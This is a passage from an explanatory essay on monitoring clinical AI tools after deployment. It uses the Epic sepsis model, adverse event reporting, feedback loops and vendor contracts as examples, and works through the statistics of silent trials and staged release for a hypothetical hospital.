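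*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) summarises several more cases, mostly from radiology. In one, by Cook and colleagues, staff tracked usage, technical failures, image characteristics and user complaints. They traced some problems to the way the hospital's systems routed cases to the software, and they changed the routing rules and replaced a model. Staff could have missed the routing problems if they had tracked only sensitivity, because a scan that never reaches the software does not count as one of its errors.

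Rohren and colleagues linked variation in false alarms to scanner make and image flaws, and found one probable case of automation bias. Schinkel and colleagues, by contrast, monitored a model that predicts blood culture results while hiding its output from clinicians, and found that its performance stayed stable even though the clinical context changed.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known monitoring failure involves the Epic sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted. Epic developed it using data from about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems and offered it to customers without FDA clearance.

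The first widely reported problem with the model came in the spring of 2020. Andrew Wong and colleagues found that its daily alerts across 24 hospitals rose by 43% as COVID-19 arrived, although the number of patients in those hospitals fell by 35%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off that April because of spurious alerts. A surge in alerts is easy to notice because each one interrupts somebody.

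The missed cases were much less obvious. In 2021, researchers at Michigan published the first large independent test, which found the low sensitivity and many false alerts described earlier. The model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays, though only 7% involved sepsis. It ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time, while Epic had reported 76% to 83%. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 whom clinicians had not promptly treated with antibiotics, and these were the patients it could most plausibly have helped.

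Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. If so, that is a good argument for local validation, and many of Epic's customers may not have tuned it either. A hospital could have found the model's low sensitivity without a research department. With 200 confirmed cases of sepsis, a measured sensitivity of 33% has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points, so a four-week silent trial at a hospital the size of the hypothetical one would have been enough.

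In 2022 Epic overhauled the model. The news site STAT reported that the company now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use, had adopted a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, and had made the model less dependent on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a model that relies on the order may only reflect that suspicion.

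Another Michigan study, published in 2024, showed how large this effect can be. When Fahad Kamran and colleagues counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, Epic's model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when they counted only those from before anyone ordered a blood culture. A hospital that monitored only the whole-stay figure would have concluded that its alert worked very well.

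Hospitals can now train the model on their own records, so the later versions have no single performance figure. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a systematic review that found such systems performed markedly differently between hospitals. Each hospital therefore has to measure how well its own version works.

### How common is monitoring?

Dolin and colleagues write that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after deployment. The number matches a 2024 review of the FDA's public documents on 692 devices, but Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues reported more narrowly that 9.0% of the documents contained a prospective study for surveillance after sale. A company may monitor its product without mentioning it in the public summary, and a company that planned a study may never have finished it. The figure is good evidence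 that the public can learn little about monitoring from these documents, but it does not measure the share of devices that are monitored.

Surveys of hospitals give higher numbers. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed 2023 survey answers from 2,425 US hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. In the federal health IT office's analysis of the 2024 survey, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of these, 82% said they evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% said they evaluated or monitored it after introducing it. The two analyses may have counted differently, so the real improvement could be smaller.

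A hospital that has checked one of its models once can also truthfully say that it evaluates its models. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a 2025 interview study, found that most institutions used ad hoc methods. One medical informatics chief recalled that the hospital had monitored nothing about five years earlier and had then settled on checking "once a year at least for right now". Another interviewee described deploying a tool and later comparing its overall performance with the published figures. At the invented hospital, an alert that failed just after an annual check would miss an extra 10 cases a week, or about 500 before the next check.

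*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) reports limited monitoring in radiology as well. Other specialties may do no better, because radiology has the most experience with AI and accounts for about 76% of the AI devices the FDA has authorised.

Published research is also limited. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases and, from 1,214 records, included 18 studies of what happens to clinical AI after development. Few followed a system in live use, and most came from high-income countries. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, which examined 25 earlier reviews, found that they consistently recommended monitoring but had little evidence from routine care. El Arab led both projects and several of the same researchers worked on them, so their findings are not independent. The review of 18 studies did not systematically search preprints,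 vendors' documents or hospitals' own reports, where much practical experience is likely to appear first.

El Arab and colleagues found almost no experiments on monitoring itself, which is a more serious gap for anyone who wants monitoring to replace prior review. There are randomised trials of AI tools, but researchers have hardly begun to compare hospitals that monitor in different ways or not at all. The individual cases show that monitoring can find faults, but not how many it misses or how much harm it prevents.

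### Rich hospitals and poor ones

Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or built their own models. The American Hospital Association fears a staff shortage at rural hospitals, but the problem is probably more widespread, since IHI thinks most health systems do not yet have the staff or funding to monitor AI comprehensively.

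Small hospitals are short of cases as well as money. If a hospital with five sepsis cases a week used the invented alert, the cumulative sum chart would take eight or nine weeks, instead of one, to detect a fall in sensitivity to 60%. Hiring another analyst would not shorten this delay. The hospital could get more cases by pooling results with other small hospitals, provided they all used the same version of the software and defined sepsis in the same way.

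Bedside staff often make up for gaps in monitoring. *Who moved my scan?* (Raz, Inbar and Avnoon, 2025) describes physicians acting as the AI's "QA testers", who work out where a tool is good enough and where its factory settings make it raise too many alerts. This helps with false alarms but much less with missed cases.

### Why adverse event reports miss AI faults

The FDA relies heavily on reports of individual incidents, which it publishes in a database called MAUDE. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths and serious injuries, but do not have to report malfunctions. Individual doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

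This works best when a device visibly breaks. If the sepsis alert misses a patient who then dies, staff may see only a death from sepsis and never connect it to the software. Even if they do, a single miss does not show that the software malfunctioned, because an alert with a stated sensitivity of 80% is expected to miss one case in five. Detecting a fault requires knowing the miss rate, which no single report contains. MAUDE also does not record how often people use a device, so 20 reports could come from a bad product or a widely used one.

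*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined devices cleared up to July 2023 and found that 5.2% had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled, lower rates than for other 510(k) devices. AI devices may really be safer, since most are software that never touches the patient. But more of them were recalled than had a reported adverse event, which suggests that companies often learn of faults without an adverse event report.

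In 2025 Boris Babic and colleagues published an analysis of MAUDE reports on AI devices that the FDA had authorised between 2010 and 2023. A handful of products accounted for almost all the reports. The researchers concluded that the reporting system was not enough to judge whether AI devices are safe and effective. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, the plan for a systematic review, predicted that reporting would be especially poor for indirect harms, such as a delay in treatment after a wrong result.

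Reports are more plentiful when the harm is physical, but they can still be hard to interpret. In February 2026 Reuters investigated TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI in 2021. By late 2025 it had received at least 100 more, and at least ten people had reportedly been injured since the change. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, said there was no credible evidence that the AI had caused any injuries. The rise is large enough to deserve a proper investigation, but surgeons may also have used the system more often or become more willing to report problems. Without the number of operations before and after the change, the reports cannot show whether the AI caused the rise.

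Medical Device Network (2025) describes a proposal in a *Nature Medicine* paper to require tools that let users report problems inside the software. Duke's error form is a voluntary example. Requiring such tools should produce more reports of faults that users notice, such as an invented diagnosis in a summary, but would do little for missed sepsis cases.

### The argument over who should do it

In the autumn of 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It received more than 100 by the 1 December deadline, and MedTech Dive reports that manufacturers, hospitals and patients wanted quite different things.

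AdvaMed, a lobby group for device makers, opposed universal monitoring requirements and said that existing quality rules provide robust ways to monitor a product after sale. Another trade group, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, argued that "locked" models, which do not change on their own, may carry less risk and need no monitoring after sale. It would reserve special requirements for unusual cases, such as models that continually update themselves.

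MDMA's argument does not account for changes in the hospital. The Pennsylvania algorithm lost accuracy because the pandemic changed the patients and their care, and a locked model cannot adapt to such changes. Five radiology societies wrote in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024) that users should expect locked algorithms to perform worse over time. AdvaMed has a better case, since a low-risk tool may not justify expensive surveillance. But quality rules that depend largely on complaints will not reveal faults that nobody notices.

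The American Hospital Association agreed that AI devices need monitoring but said manufacturers should do it, arguing that hospitals have trouble finding flaws in "black box" systems. It also asked the FDA to add AI-specific risks to adverse event reports. The American College of Surgeons also said vendors should do the monitoring. But the radiology societies had said that institutions using AI should oversee its performance as part of their own governance. Radiology departments have long run quality checks on their scanners, which may explain why they are more willing to monitor AI.

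The hospital association also wanted the FDA to focus on diagnosis and treatment and leave out clinical decision support. That would save hospitals and vendors a good deal of work on low-risk tools. But it could also exclude products like Epic's sepsis model, which hospitals generally treat as decision support and which needed monitoring as much as any other.

Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, pointed out that a faulty device may lead to extra visits, extra tests and distress for patients, which the usual measures rarely count. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist with a chronic condition, wanted companies to tell patients when AI is involved in their care and when a model has been updated.

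Vendors would still need results from hospitals' records. The Paragon Health Institute, a policy group, proposes periodic revalidation that keeps the company's code hidden from hospitals and patients' data hidden from companies. The institute also proposes continuing performance monitoring for devices whose outputs are inherently unpredictable. Fang and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring vendors to set up monitoring mechanisms.

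It would probably work best for vendors to supply and pay for the monitoring software and for hospitals to confirm a sample of diagnoses. For the invented alert, the nurse's audit of a tenth of all admissions covers 100 charts a week. At ten minutes a chart, that takes about 17 hours, nearly half of a full-time job. A vendor with hundreds of customers could spread the cost of this review through its prices and might need fewer charts from each hospital. If each hospital has to pay for its own reviewer, the poorest will probably go without.

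## Where does continuous checking fall short?

Even a hospital that can afford reviewers will find some faults late and miss others. Most monitoring evidence comes from patients whom a faulty system has already affected, and some faults leave no trace in it.

### Harm before the alarm

The invented hospital's cumulative sum chart needs about a week's worth of confirmed cases to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60%. If reviewers take four weeks to confirm who had sepsis, the alarm sounds about five weeks after the failure. At 10 extra missed cases a week, the alert has by then missed about 50 patients it would previously have flagged. If doctors find between 40% and 70% of the cases the alert misses, as assumed earlier, 15 to 30 of those 50 patients go without prompt treatment.

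Confirming diagnoses takes up four of the five weeks, so faster chart review would help much more than a better statistical test. If reviewers confirmed diagnoses in three days, the alarm would sound after about ten days, and the extra misses would fall to about 14.

Some outcomes take a long time to observe. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* gives death within six months as an example. The early results are also skewed, because a death can show within days that a reassuring prediction was wrong, but six-month survival can't be confirmed until the six months have passed.

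One way to find problems before outcomes are known is to monitor earlier signs. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes a model that predicts which cancer patients will visit an emergency department within 30 days. Its developers used "leading indicators" to check the model before the 30 days were up, and "lagging" ones once they knew who had visited. Leading indicators can reveal a broken data feed by the next morning, but they are much less useful if the meaning of the data has changed while the data still look normal.

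A five-week delay is still far better than waiting for an annual check, and no prior test could have found a fault that began later. But if the alert performed poorly from its first day, a silent trial would have shown this before any patient depended on it.

### Small groups

Dolin and colleagues warn that average performance can hide a decline in a small group of patients. Suppose that two of the invented hospital's 50 weekly sepsis cases are in patients who have recently had chemotherapy, and that the alert's sensitivity falls to 60% only in these patients. Sensitivity across the hospital would drop from 80% to 79.2%, a change too small to distinguish from chance on any chart.

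A separate chart for these patients would need 40 to 50 cases, the same as the hospital's chart. At two cases a week, that would take 20 to 25 weeks, and the alert would miss 8 to 10 extra patients in that time. It would miss about as many in a hospital-wide failure if reviewers confirmed cases immediately, but here they would all come from one small group.

A model that passes a fairness test before launch may not stay fair. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, use the term "fairness drift" for changes over time in how a model's performance differs between groups. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, a 2026 review, adds that performance may decline first for the groups a model helps least at the start. It recommends setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group instead of insisting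 on equal performance across groups. This is a sensible goal, but checking whether a group meets the minimum takes as many cases as any other performance check.

A hospital can shorten the wait by lowering the alarm threshold for the group. With a threshold of 3 instead of 5, the chart would detect the fall after about 12 weeks. It would also give a false alarm roughly every 176 cases, which is more than a year and a half for this group. That seems a good trade for one or two groups that the hospital has reason to worry about. But if the hospital divided all its patients into small groups and used the same threshold for each, it would have a false alarm every three or four weeks.

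Dolin and colleagues suggest testing whether a model's accuracy has changed for patients with particular characteristics, as well as whether its average accuracy has changed. This can reveal that the model is failing for one group of patients even when its overall accuracy is stable. However, the test still requires confirmed diagnoses, and Dolin and colleagues say that identifying the affected group and detecting gradual decline within it are among the field's unsolved problems.

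### Rare harms

If each output has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of seeing no harmful outputs among n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

n ≈ 3/p,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is where the rule of thumb for test conversations comes from. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, reviewers have to examine 30,000 outputs without finding a failure. At 50 a week, this takes 600 weeks, or more than 11 years. If the software produces 1,000 outputs a week, a fault at that rate would affect about 60 patients in the meantime. A single harmful output among those reviewed would raise the number needed to about 47,000, and each new version of the software would restart the count.

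The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful output. If they spot only half, they need to check 60,000 outputs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to evidence on treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting that they found none. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which deals with drugs, points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. A hospital that wanted the same assurance for patients over 80 would therefore need to check 30,000 outputs for those patients.

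Pooling reviews across hospitals is the best way to get a large enough sample. A hundred hospitals using the same version, each reviewing 50 outputs a week, would review 30,000 in six weeks. A single hospital could instead review cases where harm is most likely, such as every sepsis death or every message that mentions a dose. It would find faults sooner but could not calculate the overall fault rate from that sample.

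Rare harms are hard to detect in prior review for the same statistical reason, so they are not in themselves a reason to prefer it. Its advantage is that testers can choose the dangerous situations. They can test an assistant on 500 invented patients taking a drug that comes up at the hospital twice a year, whereas a monitoring team has to wait for real patients.

### Missed cases that nobody confirms

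More reviewing does not help if the missed cases are never diagnosed. Suppose the invented hospital tests for sepsis only when the alert goes off. In an ordinary week it records 40 cases, all flagged, so measured sensitivity is 100%. If true sensitivity falls to 60%, it records 30 cases, again all flagged, so measured sensitivity stays at 100% and sepsis appears to have become less common.

In practice, doctors also test some patients without an alert. If they identify half of the cases the alert missed, the records for an ordinary week contain 45 cases, 40 of them flagged, and measured sensitivity is 89%. After the failure, the records contain 40 cases, 30 of them flagged, and measured sensitivity is 75%. A chart designed to detect a fall from 80% to 60% would react slowly to this change. If automation bias made doctors test fewer unflagged patients, measured sensitivity would rise.

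Reviewing the charts of a random sample of unflagged patients helps find missed cases only if the charts contain enough information. A reviewer can't confirm sepsis from a record with no blood tests. The hospital could test a random sample of unflagged patients, which is defensible for a cheap blood test but not for a biopsy. Breast screening programmes instead wait for cancers to appear between screening rounds, so they may not learn whether a patient had cancer until a year or two after the scan.

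Some hospitals use a substitute label, such as the billing codes that staff assign when a patient leaves. Dolin and colleagues caution that these labels can be noisy and become less reliable over time. If a hospital changed its coding rules, the alert's performance might appear to fall when only the paperwork had changed. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, published in January 2026, reports that US and European regulators stress continuing monitoring but do not specify how to detect a decline, so each hospital has to choose between incomplete methods.

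### When a useful alert looks wrong

Successful treatment can also make an alert look less accurate by preventing the cases it correctly predicted. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* calls such a model a "victim of its own success". In the invented hospital, early antibiotics stopped 10 infections before reviewers could label them sepsis, so measured sensitivity fell from 80% to 75% although the alert was working as intended.

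In the preprint *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated how large this effect can be. They took a published model and its patient data, relabelled as treated some of the untreated patients the model had flagged, and changed the outcome for some of those patients from ill to well. The more often doctors treated and the better the treatment worked, the worse the model appeared to perform, although its predictions had not changed. In a further simulation, when the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% below its true value and positive predictive value about 65% below. On that scale, an alert with a true sensitivity of 80% would appear to have a sensitivity of 48%, and the hospital might switch off a tool that was saving lives.

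Retraining a sepsis model on new records could be worse than switching it off. Those records contain many patients who looked as if they would develop sepsis but avoided it because they received antibiotics. A model trained on them may learn that such patients are safe and stop flagging them. *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (Belli, 2023) describes a simulation based on 130,000 critical care admissions at two US institutions. The simulation covered retraining a model already in use, building a new model after another had been in use, and running two at once. The researchers found that using a model can undermine the assumptions on which developers trained it and make models perform worse. University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* quotes the team's description of a "model-eat-model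 world", in which one model can disrupt others that the hospital uses now or builds later.

### Proposed corrections

The most direct correction is to hide the alert for some randomly chosen patients and judge it on those patients alone. If the invented hospital hid it for 10% of admissions, those patients would include five sepsis cases a week, and the chart would take eight or nine weeks to show a failure. Doctors without the alert miss 15 of 50 cases, while equally watchful doctors with it miss 3. Hiding it for a tenth of patients would therefore lead to about 1.2 more missed cases a week, or 62 a year.

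Ansari and colleagues object that once the alert is part of standard care, withholding it becomes harder to justify. This is a good objection to withholding it permanently. Withholding it for eight weeks after an alarm, to find out whether the alarm is real, would lead to about ten missed cases, but it might be easier to defend because nobody would know by then whether the alert still worked.

Another proposal is to leave the alert on for everyone and monitor only the patients who did not get the treatment. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows when this is valid. Untreated patients mostly have low scores, so their overall error rate is misleading, and the method instead compares patients with the same score. Suppose 100 patients have a predicted sepsis risk of 30% and doctors treat 60 of them. If the doctors' choices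 among these patients were unrelated to their true risk, about 12 of the 40 untreated patients should develop sepsis. If 20 do, the score now underestimates risk.

Doctors usually have information that the score doesn't include, though, and treat the patients who look sickest. Perhaps only 8 of the 40 untreated patients then develop sepsis. Feng and colleagues show that the method still works if this gap stays constant, because a rise from 8 to 12 would still signal a change. But doctors may change how they choose whom to treat. If they begin to distrust the alert and rely more on their own judgement, they may treat more of the patients whose risk it underestimates, and the untreated group will look healthy while the alert gets worse. In a simulation where both changes happened at once, the chance of detecting the decline fell by 30%.

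The method can also be slow to detect errors when doctors trust the software too much. In another simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the model's errors grew mainly among high-risk patients, the alarm came much later because hardly any of those patients were left untreated. Trust made little difference to the timing when errors also grew among low-risk patients. A hospital therefore needs to consider beforehand which patients a change is likely to affect.

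The researchers applied their chart to real records from a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic for a version of the calculator that was not retrained. A continually retrained version adapted and stayed well calibrated. In their simulations, retraining often delayed or prevented the alarm, but sometimes this was because the model had recovered before the chart had enough cases to detect a problem.

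Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many cases the alert prevented and adding them back. In terms of weekly counts, their formulas become

corrected sensitivity = 1 − missed cases / (recorded cases + prevented cases)

corrected positive predictive value = (recorded flagged cases + prevented cases) / alerts.

The invented hospital recorded 40 cases, 10 of which the alert had missed, and treatment prevented another 10. Counting the prevented cases, the corrected sensitivity is 1 − 10/50, or 80%, and the corrected predictive value is 40/135, or about 30%. Both match the true figures.

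To estimate how many cases the alert prevents, staff need to know how many more patients doctors treat than before and how well the treatment works. Suppose doctors gave early antibiotics to 60 patients per week before the alert was introduced and 110 per week afterward, and every five treatments prevent one case. The 50 extra treatments then prevent 10 more cases per week, which can be attributed to the alert.

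A moderate error in estimating the treatment's effect changes corrected sensitivity only slightly here. If ten treatments were needed to prevent one case, it would be 78% instead of 80%. But because doctors treat the sickest patients, a careless analysis of hospital records can make antibiotics appear to cause sepsis. If staff concluded that the extra treatments had caused 10 cases, they would calculate a sensitivity of 67% and raise a false alarm. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully test whether the analysis has accounted for every such difference between patients.

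The method also covers only models that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient and influence doctors only through alerts. But many sepsis scores update throughout a hospital stay, and a doctor may be reassured when no alert appears. The correction is promising, but so far it has been shown to work only in simulations that met the method's assumptions.

Under the same assumptions, treatment does not distort the share of unflagged patients who develop sepsis. In the invented hospital, this share is 1.2% (10 of 865), and it would rise to 2.3% if sensitivity fell to 60%. A hospital without a causal model could track this share if it confirmed cases among unflagged patients and remembered that the share also rises when sepsis becomes more common.

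### When a harmful model looks right

Feedback can also make a bad tool look good. For example, a model might flag 100 intensive care patients as unlikely to survive, of whom 80 would die even with full treatment. If doctors trust the model and treat these patients less, 95 might die. The model's positive predictive value would then rise from 80% to 95% because of 15 avoidable deaths, and a monitoring team would report an improvement.

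*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that, under some conditions, a model can harm patients after deployment and still separate high-risk from low-risk patients well. It also finds that a decline in this ability may indicate that the model is helping. A hospital that monitors this ability therefore can't treat a stable result as proof of safety, or a decline as proof of harm, without knowing how doctors respond to the model's output.

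*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* advises deciding first what the monitoring is meant to detect, because some questions about a model's effects need data from experiments rather than ordinary records. For the intensive care model, the important question is whether patients live longer when doctors see its predictions. Comparing these patients with others whose doctors do not see the predictions would answer it.

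### The algorithm that predicted cost

Monitoring compares a model's predictions with an outcome that somebody chose, so it cannot show that they chose the wrong one. The best-known case is an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra help with complex health needs. Its designers used the cost of a patient's care to estimate how much care the patient needed. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study that exposed the problem, told Scientific American that cost is an efficient summary of health needs, appears in many datasets and requires no cleaning.

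The algorithm studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) predicted cost well, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, judging by signs of uncontrolled illness. Correcting the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Making AI Safety Routine* (Bhagavathula and Williams, 2026) lists reasons why less was spent on Black patients' care despite their greater illness, including poorer insurance, less access to specialists and different patterns of referral. The algorithm did not use race explicitly, but it learned from spending that already reflected these barriers.

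A team that compared each year's predictions with the next year's bills would have found nothing wrong. Testing accuracy separately by race might not have helped either if the test still used cost as the label. The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with patients' health.

This case does not show that prior review always works better. A reviewer who checked only how well the algorithm predicted cost would have approved it, and a study uncovered the fault when the algorithm was already in wide use. Bhagavathula and Williams report that later analyses prompted companies to redesign such products. Still, before a health system builds a programme around a tool, someone should ask why it predicts cost, and a reviewer who can refuse the tool has more power to insist on an answer.

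Accuracy also doesn't determine whether a hospital should have the tool at all. A clinic could use a very accurate model to predict which patients will miss appointments, then double-book their slots. Patients with unreliable transport would wait longest when they did arrive. Another clinic could use the same predictions to offer those patients a lift. The model's performance figures would be the same in both clinics, so someone has to judge how each clinic uses it.

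Patients may judge continuous checking differently from the hospital. *How Patients Distinguish Between Clinical and Administrative Predictive Models in Health Care* (2024) reports that safety efforts concentrate on models for diagnosis and treatment, and that this focus does not match what makes patients uncomfortable. Monitoring can record complaints, but patients who don't know a model exists can't complain about it or refuse it.

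### An alarm without the power to stop

Even if monitoring works and correctly raises an alarm, the invented hospital may be better off keeping the faulty alert. At a sensitivity of 60%, the alert misses 20 cases a week. Doctors, who are less watchful with the alert in place, find 40% of those, so 12 patients go without prompt treatment. Without the alert, doctors who were as watchful as before it was introduced would miss 15. Switching it off would help only if sensitivity fell below 50%.

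That limit falls further the longer the hospital depends on the alert. If doctors have lost about a fifth of their ability to recognise sepsis unaided, they would miss 22 or 23 cases without the alert. With it, they would find only about 32% of the cases it misses, instead of 40%. Keeping the alert would then be the better choice until its sensitivity fell to about a third. The hospital can avoid this by keeping a working alternative, such as an earlier version of the software or the nurses' old sepsis checks, but someone has to pay for it during the years when nobody uses it.

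El Arab's review of clinical AI after development found little direct evidence on how organisations adapt or retire models in routine practice. The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis model in 2020, which shows that a hospital can act quickly, but in that case a large number of alerts had made the problem hard to ignore.

Contracts can make it harder for hospitals to act on problems that monitoring finds. Epstein Becker Green's *Alaap B. Shah Featured in PYMNTS on Building Defensible AI Governance* explains that developers often hold the logs and performance data a hospital would need to learn why a model failed. Buchalter (2026), another law firm, warns that automatically renewing contracts can lock healthcare providers into outdated terms. Vendors also add AI to existing products through ordinary updates, so a hospital may acquire a new system without negotiating terms for it.

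The vendor may have little financial reason to hurry. Medical Economics (2026) reports that broad vendor disclaimers are standard, while in most US states the physician remains responsible for any recommendation that reaches patient care. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, vendors typically try to disclaim responsibility for outputs, particularly if the provider has customised the model. Training a sepsis model on local patients may make it more accurate but may also weaken the hospital's claim against the vendor if the model fails.

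A better contract would help. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* (2025) includes access to performance data, deadlines for reporting and fixing a decline in performance, and the customer's right to approve significant changes to the algorithm. Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026) recommends dividing liability by cause, so that a vendor could be liable for failing to deliver an update or warning, and the hospital for its own bad data. Bhagavathula and Williams want research organisations to secure the right to audit the AI tools they use in studies, and hospitals could reasonably ask for the same. A large hospital system may get these terms, but a small clinic that buys a standard subscription probably won't.

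A generative assistant often runs on another company's foundation model. The hospital has no agreement with that company, so even a good contract with the vendor may not cover changes to the model. The National Law Review advises device makers to define which changes will trigger a new assessment and to secure timely notice from their AI suppliers. A nightly benchmark might reveal an unannounced change, but if the supplier has withdrawn the old version, neither the hospital nor the vendor can restore it. They can switch the assistant off, add safeguards around the new model, or move to another supplier, but the last two options would need testing before anyone could rely on them.

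## How can the three kinds of check be combined?

The hypothetical hospital could test its sepsis alert in a silent trial first, or switch it on at once and rely on monitoring. The choice depends partly on how likely the alert is to be bad, since delaying a good alert harms patients and so does using a bad one.

### When is a silent trial worth the delay?

Suppose that a bad alert would cost 50 patients prompt treatment before the hospital withdrew it, while a good one would save 5 patients a week from that fate. A silent trial takes four weeks and identifies every bad alert. If the alert is good, the trial costs 4 × 5 = 20 patients. If it is bad, the trial protects 50. With p as the chance that the alert is bad, the trial is worth running when

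50p > 20(1 − p), or p > 20/70 ≈ 29%.

More generally, the break-even chance is the cost of waiting divided by the sum of that cost and the harm the trial prevents. It moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change to the invented figures | Patients lost by waiting, if the alert is good | Patients protected, if it is bad | Break-even chance of a bad alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 50 | 29% |
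| Each patient harmed by a bad alert counts double | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| Monitoring stops a bad alert after 14 patients | 20 | 14 | 59% |
| The hospital checks once a year, after 500 patients | 20 | 500 | 4% |
| The trial identifies only 60% of bad alerts | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| It also rejects 5% of good alerts for a year | 33 | 30 | 52% |

Counting harmed patients double makes sense if they tend to die, while most of the patients a good alert would help would have recovered without it. If both groups face the same danger, irreversible harm counts equally on both sides and the answer stays at 29%. A slow withdrawal could also produce the figure of 100. If the hospital needed five more weeks to rebuild its old sepsis checks, and 10 patients were harmed in each, a bad alert would harm 100 patients instead of 50.

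Fast monitoring is a reason for less prior review, since it doubles the break-even chance here, but only if the hospital already has that monitoring. A hospital that checks its alert once a year should run the trial even if it is 95% sure that the alert is good. Skipping the trial also leaves a hospital without a baseline, which makes fast monitoring harder.

As the last row shows, a hospital that wrongly rejects a good alert for a year loses 52 × 5 = 260 patients, so even a 5% chance of this adds an expected 13 to the 20 lost by waiting. A hospital that gets a borderline result should usually extend the trial rather than reject the alert.

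Nobody knows p with much confidence. Recall rates are a poor guide to it, because faults can go unnoticed and a product that works well in general can work badly at one hospital. If p were 10%, the trial would protect 5 patients on average and leave 18 worse off, so the hospital would do better to start using the product at once.

The assumed benefit of 5 patients a week is generous, however, because few AI devices have been shown to improve patients' outcomes. If a good alert saved one patient a week, waiting would mean saving 4 fewer patients, and the break-even chance would be 7%. Delaying software that drafts messages by a month does patients very little harm. The hospital can also run the trial while it trains staff and negotiates the contract. If those tasks take three weeks anyway, the trial delays the original alert by only one week, and the break-even chance is 9%.

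### Moving up and down in stages

A hospital can move from a silent trial to full use in stages. The software starts with no influence on care and gains independence as evidence builds up. Staged release is one answer to a speaker in an interview published by Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, who asks what local credentialing by hospitals would mean if regulators licensed AI models to practise.

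The invented hospital could use three stages:

| Stage | What the alert does | Who checks it | Evidence needed to move up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Stores risk scores that doctors never see | Chart reviewers | At least 152 of 200 sepsis cases flagged |
| Review of every output | Proposes blood tests | A doctor approves each order | No harmful order among 300 alerts |
| Sampled review | Orders the blood tests itself | A nurse audits a tenth of all admissions | None, as this is the last stage |

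The first requirement allows for the margin of error. If the alert flags 152 of 200 cases, its measured sensitivity is 76%, and the hospital can be fairly sure that the true figure is at least 70%. For the second requirement, 300 alerts without a harmful order give 95% confidence that the true rate of harmful orders is below 1%. At 135 alerts a week, this check takes just over two weeks. The hospital might accept a 1% limit for blood tests, but if the software ordered antibiotics, it should require a limit closer to 1 in 1,000, which would take 22 weeks to check.

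Doctors' approvals are poor evidence that the software is ready to act alone, because automation bias may lead doctors to approve nearly everything. The software would then look most ready when supervision is working worst. The hospital should ask a second clinician, who has not seen the alert, to judge whether each patient in a sample needed the test. It should also meet the four conditions for effective supervision, because a doctor with no time to read the orders will not find the harmful ones.

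The hospital needs stop rules for each type of fault, and it should write them before the first stage begins:

- If an automatic order seriously harms a patient, doctors go back to approving every order that day.
- If the cumulative sum chart reaches 5, nurses resume separate sepsis checks on patients without an alert.
- If sensitivity falls below 50%, the hospital switches the alert off.
- If the vendor changes the model, the new version starts with a silent trial while the old one stays in use.

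The second rule covers missed cases, which doctors cannot catch by approving orders. The 50% limit comes from the earlier comparison with doctors working alone, and the hospital would have to lower it if its doctors had lost some of their skill.

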